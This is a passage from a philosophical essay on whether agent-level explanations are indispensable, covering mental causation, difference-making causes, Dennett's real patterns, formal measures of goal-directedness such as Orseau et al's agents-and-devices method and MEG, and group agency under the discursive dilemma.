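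Each response to the argument rejects one of its premises. Reductionists, including Kim, reject the claim that the intention and the neural state are distinct. On their view, the intention is a cause because it is a physical state, and the agent-level explanation is the neural one in different words. Epiphenomenalists accept that intentions cause nothing. Both positions make it harder to claim that an adequate explanation has to mention the agent.

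If the argument works, it applies beyond psychology to every property that different physical states can realise, including those that biologists and geologists study. Unemployment, for example, would cause nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* records two reactions. Some philosophers find the argument's wide reach encouraging, because they are more confident that geological causes exist than that Kim's principle is true. Others think that we still owe an account of how such properties could be causes.

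One reply is that the intention and the neural state explain different features of the same act. A brain state explains why someone hailed a cab with one particular movement rather than another, and the content of a belief explains why the movement was a hailing at all. This fits the idea that agent-level descriptions are indispensable for some questions and not for others. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this reply may still conflict with the exclusion principle. The brain state produces the particular movement, and that movement could not have occurred in those circumstances without being a hailing, so the hailing still seems to have two causes. Defenders say this is harmless because the two causes are not independent.

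### Intentions as difference-makers

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009), take on the principle itself. They hold that causes are difference-makers, and they define these with two counterfactuals. X is a difference-making cause of Y when both are true:

- (i) X is present □→ Y is present
- (ii) X is absent □→ Y is absent

The expression "P □→ Q" means "if P were the case, Q would be the case". It is true when Q holds in all the closest possible situations in which P holds, where "closest" means most similar to the actual situation. List and Menzies let the closest situations include slight variations on what actually happened. Otherwise (i) would be true whenever X and Y both occurred.

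They illustrate the two conditions with a drug that cures an illness at any regular dose of 150 mg or more. A patient takes exactly 150 mg and recovers. "At least 150 mg" is a difference-making cause, since relevantly similar patients who take that much recover and those who take less do not. "More than 50 mg" fails the first condition, because a patient on 100 mg would not recover. "Exactly 150 mg" was sufficient for the cure, but it fails the second condition because it is too specific, as a patient on 200 mg would recover too.

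Neural states can be too specific in the same way. List and Menzies take an example from Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech, who recorded individual neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for targets. Their program predicted with 67.5% accuracy which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. It used average firing rates. Many sequences of firing can produce the same average, so the same intention can have many neural realisers.

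Suppose that the intention to reach for a piece of fruit has just three possible realisers, N₁, N₂ and N₃, and that on this occasion the monkey's brain is in N₁. Suppose also that all three would lead to the same reach. The nearby possibilities are then:

| Neural state | Does the monkey intend to reach for the fruit? | Does it reach for the fruit? |
|---|---|---|
| N₁ (actual) | Yes | Yes |
| N₂ | Yes | Yes |
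| N₃ | Yes | Yes |
| Some other state | No | No |

The intention meets both conditions, since the monkey reaches for the fruit whenever it has the intention and never otherwise. N₁ meets only the first. If N₁ had been absent, the monkey would still have reached for the fruit, because its brain would have been in N₂ or N₃ instead. So N₁ is sufficient for the action but is not a difference-making cause of it, while the intention is a difference-making cause even though it supervenes on N₁. If "cause" means difference-making cause, this is a counterexample to step 4 of Kim's argument.

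### When the result reverses

Whether the intention or N₁ makes the difference depends on what the other realisers would have led to and how close those possibilities are. If N₂ and N₃ are as close as N₁ but neither would have led to the reach, N₁ is the difference-making cause rather than the intention. The intention fails the first condition because the monkey might have had it without reaching. If N₂ would have led to the reach and N₃ would not, neither N₁ nor the intention makes the difference. The cause is then the state of being in N₁ or N₂, for which we may have no ordinary name.

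The intention and N₁ can also both count as causes. Suppose N₂ and N₃ would not have led to the reach, but are more remote possibilities than N₁. In all the closest situations in which the monkey has the intention, its brain is in N₁ and it reaches, so the intention meets both conditions. N₁ also meets them, because without it the monkey would not have reached. List and Menzies call this kind of causal relation realisation-sensitive, since a small change in how the intention is realised would remove the effect.

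Whether mental states are causes in their own right is partly an empirical matter, to be settled system by system. List and Menzies expect most higher-level causes to be insensitive to their realisers, because people are reluctant to call something a cause if its effect depends on minor details. They cite an example from the philosopher David Lewis, in which his letter of recommendation gets one candidate a job, so a rival moves to a distant city, marries there and has descendants. Without the letter, those descendants would never have lived or died, but hardly anyone would say that the letter caused their deaths.

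Jäger (2021) argues in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation* that the conditions let in too many causes. His example is a pigeon trained to peck only at red things. Scientists put a crimson disk and a blue disk in a box and happen to pull out the crimson one, and the pigeon pecks. Intuitively, the redness made the difference and the exact shade was irrelevant. But if the disk had not been crimson, it would have been blue, and the pigeon would not have pecked, so the shade meets both conditions. Likewise, if the monkey's only alternative to N₁ had been not forming the intention at all, N₁ would count as a difference-making cause alongside the intention.

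Jäger also objects that List and Menzies do not say how wide the range of closest situations is. When someone waves for a taxi, both the intention to wave and the more specific intention to wave for a taxi count as causes if the range is narrow. If we include situations in which the person intends to wave at a friend, only the more specific intention counts. If we also include some in which a sudden weakness stops the arm from moving, neither intention counts. List and Menzies say that context and the standards of each science determine what to include, but Jäger thinks this leaves the crucial choice unexplained.

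The example of the two disks does little to weaken the test for agency, because the redness still counts as a cause, as the monkey's intention would. Jäger's point about range is harder to answer. If explainers choose the range of situations, they partly decide whether the intention is a cause, and a critic may wonder how much we learn about the monkey from the result. Jäger does not conclude that mental states cause nothing. He offers a rival account on which a cause must contain all the detail the effect requires and no more. This account keeps the exclusion principle, but sometimes the higher-level state is the cause and excludes its realiser.

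Kim instead answers that he always took a cause to be something that produces its effect, and that production is more than counterfactual dependence. List and Menzies reply that nobody has explained what production is. If it only means that the cause guarantees the effect, then it includes things that are not causes. For example, a man's taking a contraceptive pill guarantees that he will not become pregnant, but makes no difference to whether he does.

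Their reply does not rule out production, and if production exists, Kim's argument may still be sound. But the test concerns what we need in order to explain behaviour, and explaining behaviour involves saying what it depends on. If the monkey would have reached for the fruit with any of the three realisers, an explanation that cites only N₁ is misleading about what the reach depended on, whatever produced it.

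### Control variables and neural summaries

List makes a similar point using control variables, which are factors whose changes lead to systematic changes in an outcome. He quotes the philosopher John Campbell, who holds that psychological variables control human actions, that physical states implement those variables, and that there are no control variables for human actions at the physical level. List adds that giving people information or motives usually influences them more effectively than acting on their brains directly.

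The claim that there are no physical control variables is too strong if "physical" includes every neural description. Andersen's program relied on aggregate firing rates, and each of the monkeys' intentions had a distinct aggregate pattern. Such a pattern leaves out the exact timing of each neuron, just as the intention does. If N₁, N₂ and N₃ share one pattern, and the monkey would not have reached without it, the pattern meets both counterfactual conditions. Yet an explanation that uses the pattern is still a lower-level one, because it cites neurons and no intentions.

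A good neural summary is therefore a more serious rival to the agent-level explanation than a complete account of every particle. List and Menzies accept that some mental properties may turn out to be identical to neural ones. The agent-level explanation still covers more cases, since it also applies to animals whose brains encode the same intention differently and to machines without neurons. It also connects the reach to the monkey's belief about where the fruit is. Someone who only wants to know why this monkey moved its arm may be satisfied with the firing rates.

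### Understanding the mechanism

Neuroscientists are unlikely to match the Martians, but they will keep finding better summaries of this kind. If being an agent consisted in being impossible, in practice, to explain any other way, people would stop being agents on the day the scientists finished, even though nothing about them had changed. On the indicative reading, we would lose one piece of evidence for their agency, and they would keep whatever capacities they had.

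List also denies that knowledge of a mechanism makes the higher-level description false. We can describe a computer as electricity flowing through microchips, as a huge number of binary operations, or as running a particular application. Engineers designed the chips and know how they work, but every software engineer still needs the description of the application. The example shows that people can understand a mechanism completely and still need a description that leaves most of it out. It does not show that anything is an agent, since most applications are not agents.

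The account of difference-making causes gives a further reason why an agent need not disappear. Learning how an intention works does not stop it from making a difference, because if N₂ would have led the monkey to reach for the fruit before anyone knew about N₂, it would still do so afterwards. The agent-level explanation can become dispensable, however, because the same research may provide a neural summary that groups N₁, N₂ and N₃ together. A system could therefore fail the strict version of the test while its intentions still caused its actions.

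Research can also count against agency more directly, by showing that an agent-level explanation was wrong. In 1983, the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet and colleagues reported that preparatory brain activity, called a readiness potential, began before people were aware of intending to make a voluntary movement. Sceptics about free will conclude that the intention is only a by-product of the real, physical cause.

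List answers that the readiness potential is arguably not a difference-making cause, partly because subjects can still call off the movement after the activity has begun. The potential is then present without the movement, so it fails the first condition. He regards the potential as part of the mechanism that carries out voluntary actions, and he expects intentions to matter more in complex actions that need planning. His answer depends on facts about the brain. If the movement had followed the readiness potential whether or not the subject went on to intend it, the intention would have failed the second condition, and explaining the movement by the intention would have been a mistake.

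The most radical prediction, which List attributes to the philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland, is that neuroscience will one day replace talk of beliefs and desires altogether. A successful replacement would have to explain what the two taxi drivers had in common and what each would have done if the road had been closed. It would need its own term for whatever the drivers' brain states share. Philosophers could still disagree about whether it had eliminated the drivers' intentions or discovered what they are.

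## Ways to measure whether the agent-level description is needed

Once neuroscientists have a good summary of a taxi driver's brain states, they have two explanations of the same ride and must decide whether the agent-level one is better by enough to matter. List's standards for this are empirical adequacy, informativeness and parsimony, but he gives no way to measure them. Other researchers have tried to quantify the comparison. Some measure how long a description is and others measure how probable it makes the behaviour, and the two measures are closely related.

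### Patterns as shorter descriptions

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) begins with six printed images, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. In every row, the printing program alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, to produce five black bars. It also added random noise, very little in one image and so much in another that nobody can see the bars.

One way to transmit an image is to send its bit map, which lists the colour of every dot in turn. This takes 900 bits whether or not the image has a pattern. For the cleanest image, sending the rule "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of exceptions takes far fewer bits. Dennett's criterion is that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

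Noise reduces the saving. Suppose a quarter of the dots are the wrong colour. Giving the position of one dot takes about 10 bits, so listing all 225 wrong dots would take about 2,250 bits, far more than the bit map. A better code uses the fact that wrong dots are rarer than right ones and needs only about 730 bits. That is still fewer than the bit map, so the bars are still a real pattern. If half the dots are wrong, no code based on the bars will help.

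Giving an image a short name such as "F" is not a valid way to shorten its description. Dennett points out that the receiver would need a system for naming every possible image, and there are so many possible images that the names would also have to be 900 bits long.

Two people can also find different patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones uses a simple rule and accepts many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to calculate much more. Both can get rich by betting on the next dot, and Dennett counts both patterns as real. He thinks two accounts of one woman's beliefs could likewise both predict her behaviour well overall and still differ on important occasions. Such a tie doesn't undermine the test for agency, because she is an agent on both accounts, but a tie between an agent-level description and a lower-level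 one would be a problem.

### A chess player made of cells

Dennett uses John Horton Conway's Game of Life to move from dots to agents. The game runs on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the whole grid perfectly.

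But observers soon start talking about things larger than single cells. A glider is a group of five cells that travels diagonally across the grid, and an eater is a pattern that can destroy a glider in four ticks. An engineer could in principle build a computer out of such parts and program it to play chess against itself. The computer would be huge. Dennett cites an estimate of about ten trillion cells for a self-reproducing machine that contains a general-purpose computer.

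Someone who recognised the chess player could predict the next move by working out White's best move, instead of calculating the states of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. As with an ordinary chess computer, the prediction fails if the program plays badly or the machine breaks, which stray debris could cause here.

This saving differs from the one in the printed images. The starting configuration and the rule already completely describe everything that will happen on the grid, and mentioning chess cannot shorten that description if it has to reproduce every cell. The intentional stance saves calculation by leaving out almost all the detail. Anyone who measures description length therefore has to decide what to describe (here the moves or the cells) and whether to count running time.

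### Measuring length exactly

Dennett took his criterion from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if nothing shorter than the series can reproduce it. *Real patterns and indispensability*, by Suñé and Martínez, builds on the theory that grew out of this idea. Let S and T be strings of symbols.

- K(S), the Kolmogorov complexity of S, is the length of the shortest program that outputs S.
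- K(S|T), the conditional complexity, is the length of the shortest program that outputs S when it can use T as an input.
- I(S:T) = K(S) − K(S|T), the mutual information, is the amount by which T shortens the description of S.

A record of a million tosses of a fair coin has a complexity of about a million bits, because no much shorter program can produce it. A string of the same length that repeats "01" half a million times needs only a one-line program. Conditional complexity measures how much background knowledge helps. If S is a recording of a conversation and T is a library of speech statistics, a program that produces S will usually be shorter if it can use T.

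Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant that does not grow with the data, so the difference is negligible for large datasets. No method can calculate K for every string, so philosophers mostly apply it to invented examples whose complexity they already know.

### Patterns that nobody needs

A pattern can shorten a description and still be redundant, because another pattern may shorten it just as well. In their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*, the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed excluding such patterns by accepting as real all and only the patterns needed to reconstruct the data completely. This is close to what indispensability means in the test for agency.

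Suñé and Martínez simplify their definition as follows. A pattern P is real if there is a dataset D such that

- (i) I(D:P) > 0, so P carries some information about D; and
- (ii) there is no Q for which K(D|Q) = 0 and K(Q) < K(P), so nothing simpler than P determines the whole of D.

The original definition used logical depth, the number of steps the shortest program takes to run. Logical depth is closer to what an observer saves by recognising the chess player. Suñé and Martínez switch to the program's length, the usual measure, and say that anyone who prefers logical depth can substitute it throughout.

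They then show that a redundant pattern can meet both conditions. They take three random strings, A₁, A₂ and A₃, each 200 megabytes long, and join them to make A. The dataset D is two copies of A, so it is 1,200 megabytes long, but K(D) is only about 600 megabytes because a program can store A once and print it twice. A₁ is intuitively a real pattern in D, since a program that has A₁ needs only the other 400 megabytes of A to print D.

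Let Q be A₁ followed by 200 megabytes of random digits unrelated to D. A program that has Q also needs only 400 more megabytes, so Q meets (i). Q meets (ii) as well, because it is 400 megabytes long and no string shorter than about 600 megabytes can determine D. Yet the random half of Q provides no information about D. Any string that carries some information about D and is shorter than K(D) will pass in the same way.

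Suñé and Martínez replace (ii) with a direct comparison. A pattern Q that carries information about D is dispensable for D if there is another pattern P such that

K(D|P, Q) = K(D|P) and K(P) < K(Q).

A pattern Q is dispensable for a dataset if it is no further help to someone who already has a simpler pattern P. Here, Q is dispensable for D because it adds nothing to A₁ and is twice as long. A pattern is real if it carries information about at least one dataset for which it is not dispensable.

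Under this definition, a complete physical account of an agent cannot make the agent-level description dispensable, because even if it contains everything in that description, it is vastly longer. A short mechanical rule is more likely to make it dispensable. Whether a thermostat's "beliefs" are dispensable, for example, may depend on whether the sentence describing them is shorter than the sentence stating the mechanical rule. A good neural summary could also replace the agent-level description if it were simple enough. Nozick's Martians could still object that they have no reason to care about length.

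The result also depends on the choice of data. Suñé and Martínez admit that any random string can qualify as real if someone constructs a "dataset" from two copies of it. They reply that the data must come from actual research, but they leave open exactly what counts. In the test for agency, a critic can therefore ask why the record lists a driver's destinations rather than the angles of his elbows.

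### An animal at a fork

Length and probability come together in a small example. A researcher releases an animal 20 times at a fork, with food on a randomly chosen side, and it heads for the food 18 times. According to a simple agent hypothesis, the animal wants food, knows where it is, and goes the right way with a probability of 0.9. According to the coin-flip hypothesis, it goes either way with a probability of 0.5. The two hypotheses give the observed sequence these probabilities:

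- Agent: 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1² ≈ 0.0015
- Coin flip: 0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.00000095

So the sequence is about 1,570 times as probable under the agent hypothesis as under the coin-flip hypothesis. Under Bayes' rule, the final odds are this ratio multiplied by the prior odds, the odds before seeing the evidence. A common way to set the prior odds is to halve a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit it takes to state. If the agent hypothesis takes 10 more bits than the coin-flip hypothesis, we divide 1,570 by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the final odds are about 1.5 to 1 in favor of the agent hypothesis.

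This is another form of Dennett's comparison with the bit map. An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for an event of probability p. The bit map of the 20 choices takes 20 bits. With the agent hypothesis, the choices take 9.4 bits and the hypothesis takes another 10, for a total of 19.4, so the pattern is barely real.

More data would help. If the animal kept the same success rate over 40 trials, reaching the food in 36 of them, the odds after the same penalty would be about 2,400 to 1.

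But coin flipping is a weak alternative to compare with the agent hypothesis. Suppose a simple device turns towards the stronger smell and makes a mistake one time in ten. If the smell is always stronger on the side with the food, the device hypothesis gives every choice exactly the same probability as the agent hypothesis does, so the two would still be tied after 20,000 choices. Only their prior odds can separate them, and these depend on the language used to describe the hypotheses. The device has the shorter description in a language that has a word for "stronger smell" and has to build up "wants" from simpler terms, while the agent might be shorter to describe in another language.

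The researcher could try to create a situation in which the two hypotheses predict different behavior. For example, she could let the animal watch her move the food to the other side while a fan blows the smell of food from the original side. A device that only follows smell would go to the original side. If the animal goes to the food, a critic can propose a more complicated device that also responds to what it sees. The agent hypothesis becomes better supported if it covers each new situation without getting longer, while the device needs another rule every time.

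### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this kind of comparison into a general method. They describe a device directly by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an agent by what it is trying to maximise. Let M_d be the weighted average of the probabilities that all the admitted device hypotheses give to the observed behaviour, and let M_g be the same average for the agent hypotheses. If the two classes start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

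P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

In Orseau and colleagues' model, an agent picks one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and makes a mistake with probability ε, and they average over all values of ε. Averaging removes a bias from the animal example, where the success rate of 0.9 came from the data it was supposed to predict. The odds favoring the agent over the coin flip then fall from 1,570:1 to about 263:1. After the 10-bit penalty, the odds favor the coin flip by about 4:1.

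Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the agent hypotheses, the triangle wanted to reach the red, green, blue or magenta balloon. Under the device hypotheses, each move depended on the last move and the contents of the cell in front. The table gives minus the natural logarithm of the probability of each path under each hypothesis, so lower numbers mean a better fit, and a difference of 7 means odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the hypothesis with the lower number.

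| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 were enough | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turned from one balloon to another (agents keep one goal) | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device |
| Turned from one balloon to another (agents may switch goals) | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
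| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

The detour to the blue balloon shows that a system can behave inefficiently and still count as an agent, because it was unlikely to reach the balloon by chance. When the triangle turned from one balloon to another, the verdict depended on whether the hypotheses allowed agents to change goals. The path overwhelmingly favored an agent if they did, and a device, just as overwhelmingly, if agents had to keep one goal.

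The method also has only two classes, agent and device, so it gave the random path a 92% probability of coming from a device even though neither class explained it well. It also classified a triangle that followed the walls as a device. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge the temptation to say that this triangle wants to avoid walls, but they think that description loses its appeal when compared with the simple rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". Their experiment could not test that judgement because avoiding walls was not one of the four goals.

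Other cases fit what Dennett and List say about them. A falling stone is easier to predict from physics, because someone who says it wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola. The thermostat is a borderline case because its mechanical and agent-level descriptions are about the same length. The agent-level description is much simpler for the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The network simply reacts to each position, but a mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a vast list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas it is easy to say that it wants to win. Even so, to predict a particular move from that goal, an observer has to be good at Go or have a program that is.

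Orseau and colleagues discuss which hypothesis, agent or device, should be penalised for the complexity of planning. In theory, one could admit every computable device and every computable goal, with weights that halve for each extra bit of length. But one of the devices is then a planner, a program that takes a goal and works out the best action. Any agent can be redescribed as a device by adding the planner's fixed number of bits, so the agent hypothesis can never lead by more than that number, however much data there is. If the weights also penalise slow programs, devices are penalised for the time they spend planning but agents are not, and everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by, for example, doubling the length penalty on goals, but there is no way to check from the behaviour whether that is the right correction.

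### How much better than chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a graded measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

Suppose a system in situation s picks one of n options, and U is the utility it might be trying to maximise. MacDermott and colleagues consider a family of policies π_β that choose option d with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected U of d in s). If β is 0 the choice is random, and the larger β is, the more reliably the system picks the best option. Each policy in the family is as random as it can be for its level of success, which keeps other assumptions to a minimum. The score comes from the policy that predicts the actual choices best:

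MEG = max over β of [average log π_β(chosen option)] − log(1/n).

Their example is a mouse that goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time when the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The best policy in the family gives an average log probability of −0.50, and random choice gives −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score the maximum of 0.69. The animal that reached its food 18 times out of 20 scores about 0.37 per choice. Over 20 choices this adds up to 7.36, the natural logarithm of 1,570. MEG therefore measures the same evidence as before, without a penalty for complexity.

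The measure has sensible properties. Rescaling the utilities does not change the score, and any goal the system cannot influence scores zero. Dennett's lectern also scores zero if we describe it as having only one option, since log 1 = 0. Oddly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always runs towards it, although MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this can add a minus sign.

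"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests MEG (maximum entropy goal-directedness) in a simulated world of 4 by 10 squares, where a system has to reach a goal in the top right corner without going over a cliff, while gusts of wind push it towards the edge. The more often the system moved at random, the closer its score came to zero. A second experiment enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges. The score of the best policy fell, because succeeding at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. But when an algorithm searched for the utility function that best fitted the system's behaviour, the score stayed high, because the system always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked as if it wanted only those.

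MEG is a weak test of explanatory need because it always compares the agent-level description with chance. A smell-following device that never made a mistake would score the maximum of 0.69. A high score rules out luck, but it doesn't show that the agent-level description is better than a mechanical one. A related proposal, *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), compares two ways of generating policies, one more goal-directed than the other. Its score is the likelihood of the observed policy under the first divided by its likelihood under the second, so the result still depends on which less goal-directed method the researcher picks.

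MEG also depends heavily on which variables the supposed goal refers to. If a utility function can refer to the system's own actions, any perfectly predictable system gets the maximum score, because the lectern trick then works on it. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving actions out of the goal. A system may also score low because the researchers didn't think to measure what it was pursuing. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different move at the start takes them to different parts of the world. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides, and say that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean the system isn't goal-directed.

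### A goal for every behaviour

The trick of saying that a system wants to do whatever it does is a problem for more than one measure, because it works for every system, as McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) show in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They represent a system by its policy, which gives the probability of each output after any history of inputs and outputs. They represent the goals and beliefs attributed to it by an imagined environment with a success signal, and assume that the system wants to maximise the chance that success occurs at least once. An attribution is permissible if the policy is optimal for that environment.

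Every policy has at least one permissible attribution, but it can be trivial, as when success doesn't depend on what the system does and every policy is therefore optimal. McGregor and colleagues therefore ask which policies are the only optimal one for some environment, so that someone who knew the goal and beliefs could deduce the behaviour. They find that all deterministic policies meet this condition and no others do. If a policy that involves chance is optimal, so are the deterministic policies it mixes, so it is never the only one. Any deterministic policy is the only optimal one in an environment where any departure from it makes success impossible.

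*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a companion paper, contains the proofs and questions whether agents can be distinguished from non-agents in the way Orseau and colleagues propose. A boulder that rolls predictably downhill is the unique best performer in a world where success requires rolling in exactly that way.

Requiring the system's beliefs to change sensibly over time doesn't exclude such attributions either, because even the beliefs attributed to the boulder can meet that requirement. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for one environment, then after new inputs and outputs the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated version of that environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that it also assumes the system has not yet succeeded, because a system that needs to succeed only once can ignore the cases in which it already has.

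The theorem confirms, as the lectern example suggested, that a test excludes nothing if it requires only that some goal fit. This is less of a problem for Orseau and colleagues' method, which does not give all goals the same weight. A goal that has the boulder wanting to do exactly what it does at each step must write out the whole behaviour, so a length penalty gives it no advantage over the bit map. McGregor and colleagues themselves doubt that such attributions would ever be useful, and they list as a limitation that their framework cannot rank one permissible attribution above another. The result does mean that the separation of agents from devices depends mostly on the penalty on goals, so a critic who rejects the penalty can reject the verdict without disputing anything about the behaviour.

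### Choosing the frame

Anyone who runs one of these tests has to choose the rivals, the priors and the language in which to measure length. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing that whether a system has agency always depends on a reference frame, a set of arbitrary commitments that an observer makes beforehand. Two of its examples concern choices that people running the statistical tests usually take for granted. An observer has to draw a boundary between the system and its surroundings, and nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries. An observer also has to choose the variables in a causal model, and sometimes only one of two plausible choices makes the system the source of its actions.

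"Arbitrary" seems too strong, because some frames are much better for prediction than others. An observer who drew the boundary through the middle of the animal at the fork would predict its choices badly. Some of the dependence on the frame also matters less as the evidence grows. The record of 20 choices is only 20 bits long, so a change of language that adds 10 bits to one hypothesis can decide the result. If a person's beliefs and desires saved thousands of bits over a year of her behaviour, the same change would make no difference. The choice of rival hypotheses is a more serious problem, because no amount of the same kind of evidence will distinguish an agent from a device that would behave identically.

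Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that if agency depended on the frame, it would be a property of perspectives and not of systems. They also do not think behaviour can settle whether a system is an agent. The best poker player may lose because of bad cards, so a record of what someone did may not show what they were capable of. Systems that behave the same way can also work very differently inside.

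The poker example counts against tests that use a single record of behaviour. It counts less against McGregor and colleagues' framework, where the policy covers what the system would do after any sequence of inputs, including better cards. The point about inner workings applies to both, since two systems could have the same policy but different mechanisms.

Kagan and colleagues therefore add a condition on how a system processes information. Simple systems react without memory, more complex ones have a memory but follow fixed rules, and in the most complex ones, the system's own activity changes the rules. They hold that only this last kind can be agents, though not all of them are. If the animal at the fork never changed how it responded to smells or anything else, it would fail this condition however well the agent hypothesis predicted its choices. AlphaGo's policy network would apparently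 fail too once training ended and its weights were fixed, although Orseau and colleagues use it to show that a purely reactive system can strongly invite the intentional stance.

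## Organisations, where the lower-level parts are themselves agents

The rival explanations so far have replaced beliefs and desires with things such as particles, firing rates or a rule for following smells. When the candidate agent is an organisation, the rival explanation still uses beliefs and desires, but attributes them to the members. Suppose a university committee denies tenure to a junior academic. An agent-level explanation is that the committee wanted good teachers and believed she was not one. A lower-level explanation cites what each member believed and wanted, and how they voted.

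This is a much stronger rival than a neural account of a taxi driver. We can also use it to work out what would have happened if the members had received different information, and anyone who can follow the first explanation can follow this one. List and Pettit often defend group agents by comparing groups with brains. They argue that we cannot understand some groups by looking only at their members, just as we cannot understand a person by looking only at neurons. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel 2026) quotes a passage in which they admit that we describe a group and its members in the same vocabulary of beliefs and goals, but do not describe neurons that way. They deny that this difference undermines the comparison, but it does mean that they need an argument about groups in particular, and they find one in the theory of voting.

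### The discursive dilemma

Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, describes a tenure committee with three members, A, B and C. Let p be "she is a good researcher" and q be "she is a good teacher". All three members agree that she should get tenure if both are true and not otherwise. Their beliefs are as follows:

| | p | q | p and q (give her tenure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
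| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent. But if the committee adopts the majority view on every question, it will hold that she is a good researcher, that she is a good teacher, and that she is not both. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. It arises because each majority is a different pair of members. A and B accept p, A and C accept q, and B and C reject "p and q". Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, traces the example to the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager, who were interested in courts. On a panel of three judges, majorities may find that a defendant had a duty of care, that his negligence caused the harm, and that he is not liable.

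Changing the voting rule does not make the problem go away. In 2002, List and Pettit proved that when the propositions are logically connected, no rule for combining the members' judgements can meet all four of these conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of complete and consistent individual judgements.
- **Collective rationality:** the resulting group judgements are always complete and consistent.
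- **Anonymity:** every member's judgements have equal weight.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that same proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

A group that wants a workable rule has to give up one of them. It could give up complete judgements and require a larger majority. With k propositions, a majority of more than (k − 1)/k guarantees consistency. For the three propositions here, the committee would need more than two-thirds, which for three people means unanimity. The members are not unanimous about anything in the table, so the committee would have no views on these propositions. It could also give A's votes more weight, but then it would lose some of what B and C know. Majority voting would work if the members' opinions lined up along a single spectrum, but List and Pettit see no good reason to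 expect that, even after discussion.

They therefore prefer to give up systematicity. One way is the premise-based procedure, in which the members vote on p and on q and the committee accepts whatever follows. Here it accepts both premises and gives the candidate tenure, although B and C think the candidate should not get it. The same beliefs lead to the opposite decision under a conclusion-based procedure, in which the members vote directly on tenure and the committee refuses it. The committee must then reject at least one of the premises, but the vote does not settle which.

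With a third premise, a group can adopt a view that all its members reject. In Roth's example, three colleagues at Chicago airport will take the train only if it is safe enough, quick enough and scenic enough. Each thinks the train fails a different one of these tests. Two of the three accept each premise, so under the premise-based procedure the group decides to take the train, even though none of them thinks they should.

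### How List and Pettit get from votes to group agents

List and Pettit's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent needs consistent attitudes to pursue its goals.
2. No fair rule that settles each question by the members' views on that question alone can guarantee consistency.
3. A group agent must therefore sometimes hold views that most of its members reject.
4. So its attitudes are not readily reducible to theirs, and we need to attribute attitudes to the group itself to explain what it does.

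List and Pettit hold that a group's attitudes supervene on its members' contributions, so the group cannot change its mind unless some member does something differently. But the members' attitudes to a proposition do not by themselves determine the group's attitude to it. In a second committee, A might accept both premises, while B and C accept p and reject q. The members' views on tenure are the same as before, one in favour and two against, but this time the premise-based procedure rejects q and refuses tenure. Someone who knows only the members' views on tenure therefore cannot tell what the committee will conclude. List and Pettit see this as a "surprising degree of autonomy".

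However, someone who also knows what the members think about p and q, and which procedure they use, can easily work out the committee's conclusion. The committee accepts "p and q" whenever at least two members vote for p and at least two vote for q, which completely describes, at the level of the members, all the cases in which it accepts "p and q". With the taxi drivers, nobody had a usable way to say in physical terms which brain states realise the intention to drive to Victoria Station. The dilemma shows that a group's view is not always a summary of its members' views on the same question, but it takes a further argument to show that we need the group's view to explain anything.

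### Attitudes weaker than belief

The philosopher Kurt Sylvan thinks the step from 3 to 4 is invalid. List and Pettit infer from the fact that few members personally believe a proposition that the group's belief in it is not readily reducible. But Sylvan argues in *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) that the group's belief may depend in a simple way on members' weaker attitudes to the same proposition.

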